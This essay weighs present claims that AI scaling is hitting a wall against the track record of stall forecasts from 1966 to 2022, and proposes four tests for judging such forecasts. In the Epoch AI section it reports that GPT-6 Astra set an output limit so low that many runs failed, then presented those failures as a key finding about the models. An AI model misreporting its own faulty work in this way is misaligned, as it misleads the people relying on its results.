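# Judging present claims of an AI scaling wall by how past stall forecasts fared

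## What scaling is and how a stall would show

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means making models more capable by giving them more text to learn from and more computing power, which requires more chips, electricity and money. Much of the progress in language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, has come from scaling, so how long it can continue directly affects how fast AI will improve.

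Since the 1960s people have forecast that progress in AI would stop, and some of them were right. A *stall forecast* is a published prediction that AI progress, or one approach to AI, will stop or slow sharply. A *wall claim* is a present-day stall forecast that says adding more of some input will soon stop working or become impossible. The record of past forecasts yields four tests for a new one, which cover its mechanism, scope, timing and accounting of costs. To apply them, a reader needs to know what goes into a model and what a stall would look like on a chart.

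### Two stages of training, and what they use up

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the later stage, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing software. After the result is checked, the training program adjusts the numbers to strengthen whatever led to success.

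According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software that gives the model tools and files, lets it apply the knowledge (Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). So trouble in one training stage does not necessarily mean trouble in the other, although RL has to build on what the model learned in pretraining.

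Both stages use *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, perform a little under 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a hundred days. Developers buy chips and the power to run them, then use the resulting compute to train on text in pretraining or on attempts at tasks in RL. After training, the model uses *inference compute* whenever people run it, including when it works through long chains of reasoning to reach an answer. A shortage at any of these steps limits the steps that follow, so there are several kinds of wall claim.

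The usual measure for the first stage is *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, which is the average error in predicting text the model has not seen. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 at three successive places, the negative natural logarithms of those numbers are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.46. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score zero. Raschka points out that the loss does not measure success at tasks, but finds it striking how well it still tracks the performance people perceive in practice.

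### Three different things called a wall

If every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10%, a loss that starts at 3.00 falls to 2.70, then 2.43, then 2.19. Each step gains less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. Returns are shrinking at the third step, but they were already shrinking at the first, along the same curve. *Scaling laws*, the fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, data and model size, have this general shape. Shrinking returns may make the next step a bad purchase, but they don't show that the trend has broken.

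A *ceiling* is a limit that more input cannot overcome. For example, if a text contains only the results of fair coin tosses, the best possible forecast gives each result a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Using a thousand times the compute would not lower that loss.

A *rate limit* is a limit on how fast an input can grow. A company that runs on one gigawatt of electricity, and can connect only one more each year, will have two gigawatts after one year, four after three and eight after seven. Its supply keeps growing, but the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four.

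A limit on how fast compute can grow makes shrinking returns worse. If every equal gain needs ten times the compute, and compute can grow only by a fixed amount each year, each gain takes about ten times as long as the last. That would look very much like a ceiling, but the remedy, building power stations faster, would be completely different.

### What a stall would look like on a chart

A stall in pretraining would show fairly plainly in the loss of new models, which would stop falling or fall by less than the scaling law fitted to earlier models predicts. OpenAI's published curve, which bears on the claim about pretraining, was still falling in November 2026.

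A stall in what models can do is harder to detect, because most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a top score. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench. Charts of those three tests will be almost flat from now on, even if AI keeps improving. The size of a score increase also doesn't show how much ability has improved, since a rise from 60% to 70% may reflect a small gain or an enormous one.

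A measure without a top score avoids the first of these problems. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and estimated each model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model that completes 80% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of six-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour. If progress were stalling, the horizon would take longer and longer to double.

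The horizon has been doubling faster. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

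How far can one trust these numbers? Ajeya Cotra's experience is a useful warning. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, where the previous best had been about five, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. But the old tasks had nearly run out, and the 95% confidence interval around those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66. (November's 27 hours is in fact close to Cotra's January guess, though on different tasks.)

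The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers take. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour estimate could become anything from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains unresolved.

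Equal doublings of the time horizon may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between about two and thirty minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier to achieve, but the recent doublings lie beyond the flat part of the curve, so it can't explain them.

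METR has also studied AI progress inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities there have recently advanced at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) METR observed no strong diminishing returns. This would be the most direct published evidence against a stall if outsiders could check more of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

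### A famous proof and an ordinary day's work

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

Nobody can read 17 million lines, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions for accepting the proof. The formal statement has to be the real Riemann hypothesis. The one used was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, so Alpöge could not have tailored it. The code has to compile. It has to prove exactly that statement, which two independent tools confirmed. Several separately written proof checkers also have to accept the result. Andrew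 Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks on the first day and compiled all 175,187 modules without an error (Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The communities certified the proof on November 21. A day later, no one had yet understood it, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

A single proof can't show how fast AI is improving. It does rule out any ceiling below the difficulty of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. But it comes from the kind of work where a machine can check every answer, which is where RL does best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that there may not have been the same speed-up on tasks that are harder to check.

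METR's own results support this caution. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports both findings in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review.

Epoch AI went further and tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It graded the output by the standard it applies to employees, with a score of 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task. In the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failing mark because an editor would reject or send back every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra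 set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under test.

The second round, in November, covered six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so that index misses something that matters a good deal in office work.

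This is strong evidence about how far models are from doing a researcher's job, but weak evidence of a stall, which depends on the rate of improvement. A model can fail every task while improving quickly. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The best average also rose from 65% to 82% between two rounds three weeks apart, which is too short a period to show a trend, but the rise does not look like stagnation.

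*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle much, but if the difference lasts, progress on messy work is slower than progress on tidy tasks, and forecasts based only on tidy tasks will predict too much too soon.

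The measurements of late 2026 show fast gains where a machine can check the answer and slower, less certain gains elsewhere, but no general stall. They don't rule out a wall, because that claim is about future progress.

### Five wall claims

People are making five such claims. The first is that developers will soon run out of human-written text worth training on. The second is that more compute in pretraining, the first stage of training, no longer produces a worthwhile improvement. The third is that the rapid gains from reinforcement learning will level off as it takes a larger share of compute and moves beyond tasks that are easy to check. The fourth is that power plants and grids cannot expand fast enough to supply larger data centres. The fifth is that revenue will not cover the cost of building and running the systems, and that investors will stop making up the difference.

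## Past forecasts of a stall and what became of them

Seven stall forecasts published between 1966 and 2022 were clear enough to check. A forecast counts as correct only if the stall came in the part of AI that the forecaster named and for the reason the forecaster gave. Under a looser test, anyone who predicted a stall would eventually look right.

The early cases are also harder to judge because some of the forecasters were advising the people who funded the research, and a funder who expects a field to stall can cause the stall by cutting its funding.

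### Machine translation, 1966

In the 1950s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation began to fund research on translating Russian scientific papers by computer. About a decade later they wanted advice on whether the research was worth the money, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

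The committee used "machine translation" to mean a program that produces useful English with no human translating or editing, and no such program existed. After eight years of work, a Georgetown University project still needed people to correct its output in 1962. The corrected version took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. Uncorrected output was cheaper but hard to read. One system translated the guinea pigs in a Russian article on space biology as "maritime piglets". In a reading test on physics texts, people with raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

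The Air Force's machine translation system cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including human correction. That was less than the $40 cost of using the Air Force's own translators, but more than the $33 that outside contractors charged. A government service that used freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and its translations were better and arrived sooner. Human correction and assembly of the finished document made up 71% of the machine system's cost, or about $26, so the freelancers would probably have been cheaper even if the computer had been free, though the two word counts aren't quite comparable.

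Raw machine output also took longer to read. Assuming that it took twice as long, ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, as Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*. There was also no shortage of translators. The government service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in an average month.

ALPAC also had a technical reason for pessimism. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, had written that the field had hit a "semantic barrier", because a program would have to understand what it was translating. Yngve was sure that fully automatic translation would come one day, but said nobody knew how soon researchers could acquire the necessary knowledge. The committee also did not rule out sudden success, though it thought it very unlikely, and it wanted the government to keep supporting computational linguistics as a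 science.

The stall came, and according to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation ended for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported that only a small number of US institutions still had projects by then. The decline was less sudden than is often claimed, since Georgetown's money had run out in 1963, the University of Texas carried on until 1975, and work in Europe and Japan continued. Hutchins faults the committee for comparing general-purpose systems with a 1954 demonstration that handled only a restricted set of sentences, and for considering only the needs of American agencies reading Russian. But he agrees that the translations were poor and didn't justify the spending.

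ALPAC's forecast therefore succeeded by the strict rule, but the funding cuts the report prompted may well explain part of the twenty-year stall. They can't explain the poor quality of the translations the committee reviewed, which predated the cuts.

### Perceptrons, 1969

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book's theorems still stand, but the one guess in it turned out to be badly wrong.

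A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. In the version that Minsky and Papert studied, each of many units takes in some of the points in an image and outputs yes or no. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI winter*, the perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, predicted that it might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages.

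Minsky and Papert proved that some simple-looking tasks are beyond such a machine if each unit sees only part of the image. One of these is deciding whether the number of black points is odd. The smallest case has two points, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 1 if black and 0 if white, and two units that see one point each. The machine should answer yes if exactly one point is black, so it needs weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and a threshold *t* that satisfy four conditions:

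- With no black points the answer is no, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first point black the answer is yes, so *w*<sub>1</sub> > *t*.
- With only the second point black the answer is yes, so *w*<sub>2</sub> > *t*.
- With both points black the answer is no, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *t*.

The two middle conditions give *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*t*, and 2*t* is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work, however long the machine trains. Minsky and Papert showed that for an image with *n* points, at least one unit has to take input from all *n*.

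A second layer removes the difficulty. One unit in the middle can detect "at least one black point", another can detect "both black", and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. In 1969, nobody had a good general method for finding the weights in the middle. Minsky and Papert guessed that the extension to many layers would prove sterile, but they presented this as an intuitive judgement and considered confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

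For about a decade, few people worked on neural networks. *AI winter* describes an abrupt end to mainstream perceptron research in 1969, and major funding for neural networks of any kind was hard to find through the 1970s and early 1980s. The missing method was *backpropagation*, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos had described it in the 1970s, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could train the middle layers to do useful work. Developers still use it to train language models, which have many layers.

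Research did stall, but much of the stall went beyond what Minsky and Papert had proved. Their proofs applied to networks with one layer of adjustable weights, but researchers and funders also abandoned multilayer networks, about which the book offered only a hunch.

### The Lighthill report, 1973

Britain's main funder of university science, the Science Research Council, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for work on fluids, to assess the field as an outsider. He spent about two months on his survey and finished it in July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and replies from other scientists.

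Lighthill may not have been fully independent. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given him a preliminary steer and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Edinburgh's AI group was pressing for an American computer at the time, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about costs. This background makes his conclusion less surprising, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

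Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or inferring the structure of a chemical. Category C was using computers to study the brain. Category B, the "bridge" between them, was what he called building robots, which included any program that mimicked human abilities in a toy world of blocks or board games. He saw respectable progress in A and C and very little in B.

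The main cause Lighthill gave was the *combinatorial explosion*. Suppose a program has to plan ahead, with 30 options at every step. It must consider 900 sequences of two steps, 810,000 of four steps and about 656 billion of eight. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two steps further. In theorem proving, Lighthill reported, this growth was rapidly cancelling out the advantage of faster machines. Programs worked only when programmers supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, and a program built on knowledge of chemistry could not be used for anything else.

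He made two forecasts from this. First, he said that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, in the 20th century. Second, he predicted that AI would split up over the next 25 years. Category A researchers would move closer to industry and category C researchers closer to biology, while category B would lose its prestige and then its funding.

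The volume's later editors write that the survey caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among Britain's academic establishment, including the funding body, and that this lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme began with a review meeting in September 1982. In a 1986 interview that Agar cites, Lighthill claimed that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

On the favourable reading, he was right. The century ended without the general system he had called unrealistic, and the successes of the decade after his forecast tended to be narrow programs that relied on expert knowledge. He also gave a date, which few forecasters do, and declined to speculate beyond it.

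John McCarthy, a founder of AI who was then at Stanford, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's three categories left no room for the field's main business, studying problem solving itself, whether in people or in machines. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made much the same objection in his reply, where he took Lighthill's category B to stand for basic research. McCarthy added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. "Heuristics", in the usual meaning of the word, were devices for reducing it.

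Chess gives some support to both Lighthill and McCarthy. Lighthill observed that the best programs played like experienced club amateurs, and McCarthy lost a £250 bet that they would do better by 1978. But in 1997, within the period Lighthill's forecast covered, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, helped by hardware that could examine about 200 million positions a second. Greater speed had overcome the combinatorial explosion, at least in one game and with an evaluation of positions that drew heavily on human expertise.

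The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle to programs that search through combinations of stored facts and rules. It proved a much smaller obstacle to neural networks that learn from examples, which Lighthill's survey barely covered. His forecast came true on its own terms up to 2000, but the limit he had found applied to one method rather than to machine intelligence in general. In Britain, his survey also helped cause the decline in funding that he predicted.

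### The "Dark Ages" panel, 1984

By 1984, companies were investing in *expert systems*, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. Many researchers and firms used Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the most popular programming language in AI.

A popular account, *This week in The History of AI*, credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank with warning of a second AI winter at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and says the winter arrived three years later. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), a transcript of the panel at that meeting, complicates this account because Minsky wasn't a panellist and appears only in a journalist's anecdote about a seminar.

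Drew McDermott of Yale used the phrase "AI Winter" in his opening remarks, where he described a worst case. Within five years, the Pentagon's big computing programme would collapse, Japan would give up on its own programme, every startup would fail, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research. McDermott said he didn't think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely.

Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier and explained how he thought a stall would come about. Large companies such as Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, he said, but there were too few trained people to staff them, so the groups included many people who had only read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers. The companies' presidents would then complain to the top of the Defense Department that they had spent millions on AI and got nothing, and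 the government would listen. Schank gave no date. His larger fear was that product development would draw people away from science, which is what he meant by the dark ages.

Ron Ohlander, who represented the defence research agency DARPA, made the forecast that has proved most accurate. He expected a shakeout "in the not too distant future" among makers of AI machines and in "all the expert system technology companies". He also expected government funding to hold up and probably grow.

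John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who built the successful expert system R1, disputed that disappointment leads to a bust. He considered four ways customers might expect too much and argued that in each case they would simply become better informed. As long as some of the systems helped, he said, people would assume they'd have better luck next time. When an audience member challenged the panel to name operationally successful expert systems other than R1, John McDermott named several but couldn't say how much money they were saving.

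Another speaker from the floor, from a Fortune 50 company with a four-person AI group, offered reassurance that his people weren't fools and would pick modest projects. He said they were also trying to drop the term "AI" and to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems", but McDermott's worst case had included hurried renaming.

The shakeout came within a few years. Personal computers destroyed the market for Lisp machines in the late 1980s and AI funding fell again, according to *AI Winter Sets In*. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline about slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry.

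Ohlander had named the right businesses and roughly the right time, although he was too optimistic about public funding. Nobody on the panel had predicted that cheap general-purpose computers would undercut the specialised ones. Schank's chain of disappointed companies plausibly explains the expert-systems half of the bust, but not the hardware half. The panel's forecast was a partial success. It was also about an industry, and the neural-network research that led to today's systems was reviving in the same years.

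### "AI winter is well on its way", 2018

In the 2010s, the neural networks that Minsky and Papert had doubted came to dominate the field under the name *deep learning*. On May 28, 2018, in *AI winter is well on its way*, the machine-vision researcher Piekniewski (2018) forecast a huge decline in deep learning, and probably in AI as a whole. He compared the coming winter to a stock market crash, almost certain to happen but impossible to time, and said he had no idea how deep it would be.

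Some of Piekniewski's evidence was about mood, and signs of mood can be made to fit almost any forecast. Andrew Ng, one of the field's best-known promoters, had gone from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018. Piekniewski also thought interest within Google and Facebook was winding down, and he took a change of job title at Facebook as a sign of this.

His technical argument was better. AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in 2012, had about 60 million adjustable parameters. He wrote that models a thousand times as large probably existed by 2018, but he doubted that they were even a hundred times as capable. In image recognition, performance had more or less levelled off by the time researchers were using 100 times AlexNet's compute. More compute helped little without far more data, and he believed that data on that scale was available only in simulated games, where a program can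 generate its own.

He was mistaken about the data. Image recognition in 2018 relied on pictures that people had labelled by hand, which are slow and costly to produce. A language model needs no such labels, because the next word of any text serves as the correct answer. The internet was full of suitable text, and OpenAI released its first GPT model two weeks after the blog post. (Piekniewski's demand for a thousandfold gain in capability was also a poor test, since shrinking returns can still be worth paying for.)

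He was much closer to right about self-driving cars, which he considered the biggest blow to deep learning's reputation. Nvidia's test car couldn't go ten miles without a human taking over, and in March 2018 an Uber car in self-driving mode had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) listed the dates carmakers had promised for full autonomy: 2018 for Tesla, 2019 for General Motors and 2021 for Ford. All three missed their dates.

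Piekniewski's forecast would have been right if he had said only that commercial self-driving cars would arrive years later than promised. Instead he treated the delay as a sign of what would happen to the whole field, and the AI winter he predicted didn't come. In *AI winter*, an update that October, Piekniewski (2018) reported that nearly a quarter of a million people had viewed the original post, and he took its popularity as almost a proof that something was going on behind the scenes.

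### A bill that nobody could pay, 2019

Doubts about AI were common at the end of 2019. Mind Matters (2019) reported that at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared deep learning to the dog that caught the car, and Yoshua Bengio complained that systems learned in a very narrow way. According to *AI Winter Sets In*, some observers also thought that costs on the scale of the $570 million Alphabet had disclosed for its AI subsidiary DeepMind could shake the industry's confidence.

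Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told Wired in December 2019 that scaling worked but was becoming too expensive to continue. The cost of the top experiments was rising about tenfold each year, he said, and had already reached seven figures. He said it would not reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford that, so at some point the field would hit a wall. He thought it already had in some ways.

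Pesenti gave no date, but his numbers imply one of about 2022. A cost of a few million dollars that grows tenfold a year reaches hundreds of millions in two years and billions in three, so by then either the growth would have slowed or someone would have paid that much. The growth slowed, and companies paid. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later put the cost at more than $100 million. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said models then in training cost about $1 billion.

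He was right that the growth rate couldn't last. A cost of $5 million in 2019, growing tenfold every year, would have reached $50 trillion in 2026, more than the United States produces in a year. But he mistook a limit on the growth rate for a limit on the cost itself, which grew more slowly and still passed the level he had called impossible.

The weak step was "nobody can afford that". Whether a company can afford an experiment depends on what it expects to earn from the result, or on what investors expect, and Pesenti reckoned only the cost. ALPAC had asked what translation was worth to the people who read it. In 2019 there was no product like ChatGPT from which to estimate demand, so the omission is easy to forgive. (Neil Thompson and colleagues published a more detailed forecast in 2020 that also rested on the cost of compute.)

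### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", 2022

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably deep learning's most persistent critic, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. Piekniewski had praised him four years earlier for standing up to the hype.

The essay's claim is weaker than its title suggests. Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, unlike laws of physics. He also argued that they measure the wrong thing, because a model can get better at predicting words without getting better at understanding them. He pointed to recent papers in which larger models had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. He proposed combining neural networks with *symbolic* methods, programs that manipulate explicit rules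 and facts as algebra or ordinary software does. He gave no date by which to judge the claim.

Marcus's essay soon looked badly timed. ChatGPT appeared eight months later. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and did much better than earlier models on tests of reasoning and common sense, two areas where Marcus had seen scaling falter. The essay became a running joke among many people in the field.

Marcus has defended his essay ever since. In March 2024 he argued in his newsletter that deep learning still faced the same fundamental challenges as two years before. He says he had argued that scale alone wouldn't cure particular faults, above all the tendency to make things up and reason unreliably, not that progress would end, and that these faults remain. He took reports in late 2024 of disappointing gains from larger models as confirmation. He has also claimed the later success of models that write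 and run code as a victory for the hybrid systems he had recommended.

Much of this is right. Models still state falsehoods with confidence, years and several generations later. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own faulty experiment at Epoch AI is the sort of error Marcus meant. Developers did add reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and tools to pretraining. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also relied on Lean, which is a symbolic system.

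But Lean only checked what Claude, a deep neural network, had helped to find, and the gains from reinforcement learning are also gains in deep learning. Deep learning as a whole, which is what most readers took the title to mean, hit no wall. Marcus has a strong case for the much narrower claim that making networks larger, with nothing else changed, won't produce a reliable reasoner. Still, someone who acted on the title in 2022 would have missed the fastest progress in the field's history.

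The defence is also weak because a fault such as making things up can become much rarer without disappearing, and Marcus can call the problem unsolved as long as one example turns up. To settle the matter, he would have needed to say in 2022 what error rate, in what year, would count as a wall.

### The seven cases side by side

Of the seven, only ALPAC meets the strict rule in full.

| Forecast | Mechanism | Scope | Timing | Economics | Outcome |
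|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966 | Programs couldn't understand the text, so people had to correct the output | Machine translation without human editing | No "immediate or predictable" prospect; no year | Compared machine and human costs per 1,000 words | Success: US funding dried up for about 20 years, partly because of the forecast |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Proofs for one layer of adjustable weights; a guess for more layers | Perceptrons, with a conjecture about multilayer networks | None | None | Theorems hold; conjecture failed by 1986, after a long funding drought |
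| Lighthill, 1973 | Combinatorial explosion | General-purpose AI; narrow applications exempt | To the end of the 20th century | Judged research spending by its results; no comparison of costs | Disputed: right up to 2000, but the limit applied to one family of methods and the report helped cause the British decline |
| AAAI panel, 1984 | Poorly trained corporate groups disappoint their employers (Schank) | AI machines and expert-system companies (Ohlander) | "Not too distant future" | Companies stop paying when results disappoint | Partial success: bust in the late 1980s, but cheap personal computers sank the Lisp machines |
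| Piekniewski, 2018 | More compute is little use without far more data | Deep learning, probably all of AI | "Perhaps sooner rather than later" | Corporate interest fading; no figures | Failure, though right about delays to self-driving cars |
| Pesenti, 2019 | Cost of top experiments rising tenfold a year | Largest deep-learning experiments | None stated; about 2022 implied | Counted costs, left out revenue | Failure: costs passed $100 million, though growth did slow |
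| Marcus, 2022 | Scale doesn't bring understanding or reliability | "Deep learning" in the title; scaling alone in the later defence | None | None | Disputed: failure for deep learning as a whole, with a strong case on scaling alone |

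## Four tests for a stall forecast and how much they can prove

Before the outcome of a stall forecast is clear, a reader can apply four tests by checking whether it names a cause, keeps to one application, compares costs and gives a date. The first three tests are based on ALPAC's forecast, which did all three.

| Test | Question | Pass | Partial pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | What would stop progress, and how could someone measure it? | Gives a cause and a quantity that would show it at work | Gives a plausible cause but nothing to measure | Relies on mood, analogy or general doubt |
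| Scope | How much of AI would stop? | Claims no more than the evidence covers | Goes somewhat beyond the evidence, or hedges in the text what the title claims outright | Uses evidence about one method to forecast a stall in all of AI |
| Timing | By when could the forecast turn out wrong? | Gives a date or a range of dates | Gives figures that imply a date | Gives no date, or only a word such as "soon" |
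| Deployment economics | Will what users or funders pay cover the cost of building and running the systems? | Estimates the cost and what people would pay, or already pay for an alternative | Estimates only one of the two | Estimates neither |

Naming a mechanism should help because other people can then check whether the obstacle exists, how close it is and whether anyone has found a way round it. A forecast passes this test if somebody could check its mechanism, even if the mechanism turns out to be wrong.

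A narrow forecast is more likely to be right than a broad one. Suppose AI has three promising methods, and each independently has an even chance of stalling. A forecast that one particular method will stall is right half the time, but a forecast that all three will stall is right only one time in eight. A narrow forecast also stays true when researchers change methods. The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described was still a problem for search programs after most researchers had moved on to neural networks.

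Including a date does less to make a forecast accurate, since it doesn't fix a bad argument. But a date makes it possible to show that the forecast was wrong, which gives the forecaster a reason to be careful. Without one, a forecaster can keep predicting an imminent wall for decades.

The fourth test is needed because costs can stop a technology that is still improving. Executives at a large European supermarket chain dropped a deep-learning system that had markedly improved predictions of which products would sell, because they thought it would cost too much to train and run. The example comes from *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), a magazine version of their 2020 forecast.

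### A worked example: the price of a 5% error rate

That earlier forecast shows how the scoring works. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers on five tasks, including translation and image recognition, to find out how much compute each improvement had taken. Their best data came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. The error rate is the share of test pictures where a model's first answer doesn't match the label.

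The argument began with theory. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of adjustable parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Deep-learning models usually have more parameters than examples (one leading system had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million pictures). To keep that surplus, developers have to add parameters as they add examples, so compute grows at least with the square of the number of examples. Error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Dividing the error by *k* therefore takes at least *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many examples and *k*<sup>4</sup> times the compute. Halving the error should take at least 16 times the compute.

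In practice, halving the error had taken far more compute. Thompson and colleagues plotted error against compute on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line. From the slope, they estimated that compute had grown with the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9. Little of the extra compute came from better chips. NASNet-A, a 2018 model, had half the error rate of AlexNet and used more than 1,000 times the compute, but better hardware accounted for only a factor of six. The rest came from using more processors or running them longer, both of which cost money.

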